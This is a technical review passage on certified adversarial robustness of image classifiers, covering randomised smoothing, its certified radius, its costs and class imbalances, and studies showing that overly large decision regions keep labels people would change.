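Measuring accuracy in noise is also an easy way to check for gradient masking, because it doesn't rely on gradients. Ford and colleagues tried several ImageNet defences that others had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

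### A majority vote with a guaranteed radius

Randomised smoothing uses noise to build a new classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier gives an image whichever label the base classifier gives most often to its noisy copies. Suppose the base classifier labels a share $p$ of the copies "cat", where $p$ is more than one half. The smoothed label can't change within a distance of

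$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

In the proof, we look for the base classifier that would be easiest to attack. Suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ of length $r$ to the image $x$.

1. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the image. In the worst case, the base classifier's cat region contains a share $p$ of the old cloud but as little as possible of the new one.
2. At a point $x'$, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is $\exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(x'-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$. This ratio depends only on how far $x'$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$.
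3. The worst cat region leaves out the points where the ratio is highest, which are those farthest along $\delta$. It is therefore a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.
4. The changed image is closer to this boundary by $r$, so the share of "cat" labels falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$.
5. This share stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

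With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33$, or 0.58. If the runner-up label's share $q$ is also known, the radius becomes $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right)$, which is at least as large.

No proof based only on $p$ can give a larger radius, because the base classifier could be the half-space in step 3, for which the label can change just beyond that distance. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves every image's label the same, and the certified radius equals the true margin.

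Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constant without constraining the network's layers, because the averaging limits the slope. Cohen and colleagues note that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance for any base classifier.

The same formula gives two different results. If a classifier labels 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly at $\sigma = 0.1$, half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of a point it mislabels. But the smoothed classifier's label for the original image stays the same under any change smaller than 0.23.

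### Estimating the share from samples

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the majority label, then 100,000 new copies to count how often that label occurs. It uses the count to calculate a lower limit on $p$ that is correct with at least 99.9% probability, then uses this limit in the formula. If the limit is not above one half, the program abstains.

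The number of noisy copies caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues round this to $4\sigma$. The cap is $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 copies and about $4.3\sigma$ for a million, so large radii require strong noise.

The base classifier has to recognise images in this noise. Ordinary training doesn't teach it to, because photographs and noisy photographs hardly overlap in image space. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet pictures and certified 500 test images:

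| Certified radius | Best noise level | Unchanged images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying an image took 110 seconds on one graphics processor, so certifying 50,000 images would take about two months. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

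### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier's boundary may run within 0.01 of an image whose certified radius is 0.58. A sliver of another region contains few of the noisy copies, so it hardly affects the vote, but the base classifier still misclassifies an input inside it. A developer who certifies a smoothed classifier and then deploys the base classifier to save time has no certified robustness.

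The guarantee is also probabilistic. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample, so we should expect at most ten false certificates in 10,000. An attacker can't push this chance above 0.1% by choosing a particular image, because the limit holds for every image.

An attacker may still be able to make the program abstain, because the share of the correct label can fall to just over one half near the edge of the certified radius. The smoothed classifier's label is still correct there, but a limited number of samples isn't enough for the program to determine which label has the majority.

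### Smoothing can shrink a region

A majority vote changes the shape of the decision regions. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved that any bounded region (one that fits inside some ball) shrinks and eventually disappears as the noise grows.

The ball of radius 5.71 shows how. A point at distance $t$ from its centre has noisy copies at a distance of about $\sqrt{t^2 + \sigma^2 d}$ from the centre. Most of them stay inside a ball of radius $R$ only if $t$ is less than about

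$$\sqrt{R^2 - \sigma^2 d}$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$ in 3,072 dimensions, smoothing reduces the ball's radius from 5.71 to about 1.4. The image at the centre loses three quarters of its margin, and the certificate covers a distance of only 0.23 out of the remaining 1.4. If $\sigma$ rises to just over 0.103, most noisy copies of every point fall outside the ball, and no point can receive a certificate.

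With $c$ classes, a label can win the vote with less than half of the copies, so the region can still exist at a slightly larger $\sigma$, although it can't be certified there. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that it disappears completely once $\sigma$ exceeds $R\sqrt{c/d}$.

Regions that stretch to infinity can shrink too. With only two classes, if one region fits inside a cone, its tip recedes as the noise grows and the other class takes over the space, whereas a half-space keeps its shape. Smoothing therefore favours classes that surround others over compact ones.

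Every image lies in a ball of radius $\sqrt d/2$ around a uniform mid-grey image. Mohapatra and colleagues warn that, by the theorem, a class whose region fits inside this ball has no certifiable images once $\sigma$ reaches 0.71. Real regions probably don't fit, because noise pushes colour values below 0 and above 1 and the network labels those inputs too. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of their ImageNet images at radius 3 with $\sigma = 1.0$, which would be impossible if every region lay inside the ball.

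### Some classes lose more than others

Compact classes should lose the most accuracy under smoothing. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noisy images. At a noise level of 0.5, its accuracy was 98% on one class and zero on more than three quarters of the classes.

Training on noisy images reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. These figures are for CIFAR-10 networks trained and smoothed at the same noise level. The average radius over all images includes mislabelled images with a radius of zero.

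| Noise level | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, correctly labelled images | Average radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

As the noise increases, the images that the classifier still labels correctly get larger radii, but beyond a noise level of about 0.5 it mislabels so many others that the average radius over all images stops rising. Accuracy fell on cats, among other classes. At a noise level of 1.0, the classifier recognised about 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

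Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the gap to shrinking regions. Training with noise counteracts the shrinking by expanding compact classes, but they argue that the two effects don't cancel exactly and that strong noise can make some compact classes expand too far. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image per step instead of one narrowed the gap only slightly. With 50 copies and a noise level of 0.5, accuracy on the worst class fell to zero.

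The theorems prove that shrinkage happens, but the table is weaker evidence that the shrinkage causes the gap. Accuracy already ranged from 78% to 96% across classes without any noise, and noise also hides the fine detail that separates a cat from a dog. Telling these causes apart would require measuring how compact each class's region is.

### Weak guarantees in the l-infinity norm

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so the region it certifies is an l2 ball. In $d$ dimensions, the l2 norm of a change is at most $\sqrt d$ times its l-infinity norm, so a certified l2 radius of $R$ guarantees an l-infinity radius of $R/\sqrt d$.

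A radius of 0.58 certifies 2.7 brightness steps on a CIFAR-10 image, but a radius of 1.0 certifies only two thirds of a step on a 224-pixel colour image. Certifying the usual limit of eight steps on the larger image would require an l2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that radius requires a noise level of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from dark to bright.

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), this conversion can still achieve state-of-the-art certified robustness in the l-infinity norm. So other noise distributions have not solved the problem. Mohapatra and colleagues cite three papers from 2020 that prove limits on the trade-off between accuracy and certified radius, including one by Blum and colleagues on l-infinity robustness for high-dimensional images.

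Higher resolution doesn't always weaken the l-infinity guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable in stronger noise. If each pixel becomes a block of $b$ by $b$ pixels, as in the enlarged digits, averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of $b$, so the classifier can tolerate $b$ times as much noise. The certified l2 radius and $\sqrt d$ then both grow by a factor of $b$, and the l-infinity limit stays the same.

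### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, places a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because it applies to any base classifier, including the two networks combined. A developer can therefore certify a pretrained classifier without retraining it on noisy images.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps, and they learn to do this by predicting the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy picture. The method picks the step whose noise level matches $\sigma$, obtains the model's estimate $\hat\epsilon$ and subtracts all the estimated noise at once. The classifier then receives

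$$x + \sigma(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)$$

where $x$ is the original image. With a large pretrained classifier, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at the smallest radius tested.

More denoising steps don't necessarily help. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), explains that errors accumulate from step to step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested a version with several steps and found that each extra step also introduces new randomness. Taking a vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy.

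Hedayatnia and colleagues instead train the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. For each training image, they adjust the noise along the gradient so that the denoised picture confuses the classifier, then train the classifier on that picture. This is adversarial training applied to the noise. They compare it on ImageNet with the 2022 method, both with the original pretrained classifier and after retraining on randomly noised and denoised images:

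| Certified radius | 2022 method, pretrained | 2022 method, retrained | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results, but they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each percentage has a sampling error of up to five points. Their classifier also had 87 million parameters, while the one in the 2022 experiments had 305 million. The 71.1% from the 2022 experiments is therefore harder to beat than the 62% and 68% in the table.

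### Smoothing and slope limits in 2026

As of October 2026, smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the two leading approaches to certified l2 robustness, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. On ImageNet at radius 1, the smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 64%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, a gap far too large to be sampling error. Smoothing can use a powerful pretrained classifier without restricting its layers, but each certificate needs 10,000 runs and holds only with high probability.

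The contest is closer on CIFAR-10. The smoothing results below include SmoothAdv, a method from 2019 that trains the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed one:

| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

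The largest LipNeXt certifies 68.6% at a slightly larger radius of 0.28, and it labels 92.7% of unchanged images correctly. The best smoothed classifiers at a radius of 0.25 manage only 75% to 84% on unchanged images. At larger radii smoothing is ahead, since LipNeXt's certified accuracy is already down to 55.8% at 0.42. (LipNeXt also trained on generated images, so the comparison isn't between methods alone.)

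Smoothing is weak at small radii partly because it uses one noise level for every image. Weak noise can't certify a large radius, and strong noise makes the classifier mislabel images that it could have certified at a small radius with weaker noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image.

This could break the proof, which assumes that the image and its altered version get the same noise level. Sun and colleagues showed that the noise level only has to stay constant within the certified radius. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level, and certify that choice as they would an ordinary label. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error are added together.

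The extra classifier increases computation at prediction time by about 60%. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements in certified accuracy of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier methods with adjustable noise, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. A relative improvement of 20% would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%, for example.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the number of runs by treating the network as linear near each image and approximating how noise spreads through it. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, with certification almost ten times as fast. Standard smoothing assumes nothing about the network's shape, so the faster method is an improvement only if its certificates account for the error in the linear approximation.

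## When a decision region is too large

Slope limits and random smoothing can guarantee that a classifier's label stays the same within some distance of an image. The guarantee is useful only if the correct label also stays the same within that distance. If a few pen strokes turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 and the classifier still labels the image "3", its decision region for "3" is too large. Researchers call this excessive invariance. They usually define the correct label as the one most people give the image.

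*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) describes the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label. No attacker can change its answer, so its input margin is unlimited, but it is useless. Another example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. An attacker can add strokes just under half brightness to a 1 so that people see a 4. The rounding removes the new strokes, so the classifier still receives a 1.

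### A margin wider than half the gap

In a hypothetical line of images, a 3 at position 0 gradually turns into a 5 at position 1, and people switch from answering "3" to "5" at position 0.5. A classifier that gives the 3 a margin of 0.7 labels every image up to position 0.7 as "3", so it mislabels those between 0.5 and 0.7. It can't give the 5 the same margin, because the images between 0.3 and 0.7 would then need both labels.

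If people switch at some other position $s$, the largest margin that causes no mistakes is $s$ for the 3 and $1-s$ for the 5. At least one of these margins is at most half the gap. A boundary halfway between the two examples can also be wrong. If people switch at 0.3, it mislabels the images between 0.3 and 0.5.

### Changing a picture while its logits stay fixed

Real decision regions extend a long way into pictures of other classes, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a network that has as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards from any outputs to an image. The first outputs are the logits, one for each class, and the others have no effect on the label. The experiment has three steps:

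1. Pass two pictures, A and B, through the network.
2. Combine A's logits with B's other outputs.
3. Run the network backwards to find the image that produces this combination.

The resulting image looks like B but has exactly the same logits as A, so the network assigns both images the same class probabilities. This worked for almost any pair of images from MNIST or ImageNet. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18. A ResNet-152 can't be run backwards, but a gradient search also found images with nearly matching logits for that network.

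A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and an ImageNet classifier outputs 1,000 logits. In an invertible network, the images that share one set of logits therefore form a surface of 149,528 dimensions, all inside a single decision region. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reports that such images are also connected. The network's confidence stays nearly constant along a straight line from a source image to another image that looks almost identical to a picture of something else.

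Like the long strip of land, these huge regions can still have small margins. The experiment also puts no limit on the size of the change, so it doesn't show that a region is too large at any particular distance from an image.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute overly large decision regions partly to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding some features that predict the label but not for using all of them. To correct this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs the network doesn't use for classification, and train the network to make that prediction fail. After this training, swapping the unused outputs of two digit images changed the style of the digits but not their identity.

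Another test of the remedy used digits with one added pixel, whose position revealed the label during training. When the pixel was removed for testing, the invertible network's error rate was 57.1% after training with the usual loss and 34.7% after training with the new one.

### Small changes that people notice and networks ignore

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* whether a decision region can be too large even within the distances that defences aim to protect. They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand large changes to the input.

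For each of 100 test digits, the researchers' program took training images of other digits and rotated, shifted, skewed or resized them slightly. It chose a close match to the test digit and moved each of the test digit's pixels towards it, up to an l-infinity limit. A second version changed about 26 of the 784 pixels by any amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

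Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered test images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Change | Successful, by program | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels, by any amount | 55% | – |
| l-infinity limit 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l-infinity limit 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

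Changes of 0.3 were enough to change the label people gave to about a fifth of MNIST digits. This limit looks safe if one measures only the distance between classes, since half the smallest such distance is 0.37. But people's boundary can be closer to an image than the halfway point to another class, as in the example where they switch at 0.3.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether each network gave the successfully altered digits the same new label as people did. The table compares this agreement with ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct. ABS classifies a digit by how well a separate model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS first rounds each pixel to black or white.

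| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement, 26-pixel changes | Agreement at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity limit 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, l2 limit 2 | 1% | 0% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 8% | 0% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

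The undefended network agreed with people most often in every test, but the samples are small. At a limit of 0.3, there were only 21 successful alterations, and the undefended network matched people on seven of them while the adversarially trained network matched on none. The undefended network still disagreed with people on the other 14, so robust training isn't the only cause of the disagreement. The table also counts any answer that differs from people's as a disagreement, even if it was neither the digit's old label nor its new one.

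As the l-infinity limit used in training rose from 0 to 0.4, networks' agreement with people fell. Even with limits of 0.1 or less, agreement was lower than for an undefended network. The unwanted invariance also extended to larger changes than the robustness did. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, but was more likely than an undefended one to miss real changes of that size.

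### A correct certificate for the wrong label

One of the networks was proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 digits that their program had altered within this limit. It gave the original label for 96% of them, but its label matched people's for only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, its label matched people's for 12%.

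The proof is mathematically sound, but it shows only that the network keeps the test label within the limit, not that the label is still right. Any network that never changed its answer would have about the same low agreement, since people gave 88% of the hand-altered digits a new label.

Such a network can do well on test images because they don't include the altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. The first coordinate of each input is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second coordinate is +1 or −1. Its sign has almost no connection with the label in general, but nearly always matches it in the data researchers collected.

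A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is accurate on these data, and no l-infinity change below 1 can change its prediction. But a change of just over 1/2 to the first coordinate can change the true label. The classifier's margin is therefore almost twice as large as it should be, yet its measured robust accuracy is nearly perfect. MNIST has similar features. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and perturbations of 0.4 don't change it.

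### Estimating the largest sensible change

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (2022), Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones calculated a limit, $R^*$, from the training images alone. For each image, they took as many nearest neighbours from another class as the image has dimensions, and found the weighted average of these neighbours that lies closest to the image. $R^*$ is the smallest distance between an image and its weighted average in the whole collection, measured in the l2 norm.

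If the average still shows the original class, a robust boundary has to curve to keep it inside that class's region. If the average no longer shows that class, training the network to give it the original label teaches the network a wrong answer.

| Collection | Half the smallest distance between classes | $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.80 | 0.91 |
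| MNIST | 1.20 | 1.65 |

Another table in the paper gives 1.00 and 0.53 for SVHN. Kienitz and colleagues state that $R^*$ is below half the class distance on common benchmarks, but this is true for only two of the four. On CIFAR-10, about 132 of the roughly 450,000 pairs of an image and a rival class had an average closer to the image than half the class distance. Most of these averages were blurred pictures with no recognisable object.

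Kienitz and colleagues regard $R^*$ as the largest feasible perturbation size. That would rule out the usual CIFAR-10 limit of eight brightness steps, which allows an l2 length of 1.74, three times $R^*$. But a change of that length doesn't necessarily produce a blurred average, which lies in one particular direction and may require changes of more than eight steps at the edges of objects.

The training experiments also gave mixed results. Adding a larger set of these averages to the CIFAR-10 training images, with the original labels, lowered test accuracy but raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 52.1% to 60.0%. $R^*$ supports the claim that some images become ambiguous at short distances more strongly than the claim that training beyond $R^*$ reduces robustness.

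### People tested on attacked photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could go by adversarially training networks of different sizes on up to 100 million generated images and extrapolating the results. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

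Their best network, which held the record when they published, was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that this network got wrong. The three people averaged about 64% correct, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

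Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the four people labelled them correctly, or were confident when they did. For 39% of these images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. A network could score 100% on this test only by keeping the old label on images that people would relabel, which is excessive invariance. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%.

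The close match between the two estimates of 90% is less informative than it looks, because one extrapolates far beyond any existing network and the other depends on the images that fooled one particular network. People were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, which means they misread 11% to 15% of the originals. Pictures that are hard to recognise even without an attack therefore account for at least three of the nearly ten points missing from the human score. A larger study with people from outside the team could raise or lower the figure.

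*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) supports the basic finding that an attack within 8/255 can change what people see. It describes attacks on a CIFAR-100 classifier, one of which turned a house into a road. People at a lecture agreed with the attacker's target label when they chose from a short list of classes, which is an easier and less formal test than free labelling.

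In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people noticed the change in over 80% of images altered by 8/255, the usual limit. This suggests that the limit is too large for an attack meant to go unnoticed. It doesn't show that the correct labels changed, because people can notice an alteration and still see the same object.

### Fitting the margin to the image

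Advocates of large margins can reply that the problem is using one distance for all images and directions. An example from Tramèr and colleagues supports this. Replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an l2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, so no single l2 limit is right for both.

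They also prove that finding a perfect substitute distance is as hard as the classification task itself. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one example of each class would be enough to label every image correctly, by choosing the nearest example. But the reply requires only a margin for each image that stops before people change their answer. If people switch their answer 0.3 of the way from an image of a 3 to an image of a 5, margins of 0.3 for the 3 and 0.7 for the 5 cause no mistakes along that line.

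Existing methods don't measure where people would change their label for an image. MMA training, for example, sets the size of each perturbation by the image's distance from the network's own boundary. Kienitz and colleagues tested an MMA network on their 132 CIFAR-10 averages. It kept the original label for 93% of them, with an average confidence of 98%. The other three robust networks with reported results kept it for 79% to 94%, but their average confidence was only 54% to 64%. The MMA network was the most overconfident of the four on these mostly unrecognisable pictures, although 132 examples is a small sample.

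Other methods try to restrict margins directly. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that larger perturbation limits in training give more images an excessive margin in some directions, which may lower accuracy on unchanged images. Helper-based training, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, adds examples twice as far from the image as the adversarial ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) explains that these examples keep the boundary from moving too far out.

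In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) present a method for handling large changes to an image, some of which alter what people see and some of which don't. They report the best results then achieved on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 16/255, and better results than established methods at 8/255. This is good evidence that following people's labels more closely needn't reduce robustness. However, accuracy at a fixed limit doesn't measure whether a network responds when the correct label changes.

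Training on altered images with new labels tests the reply more directly. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error when a network trains on both kinds of example at the same time. People had to label the altered images because the program that generated them in earlier work sometimes assigned the wrong labels, which makes the approach expensive for large collections.

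Tramèr and colleagues tried the easier approach of rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

The reply is therefore sound in principle, but no method has yet been shown to find the right margin for each image without human help. Their finding that even small training limits increase invariance also suggests that choosing a better size may not be enough. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave a network's label the same, calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against these large ones.
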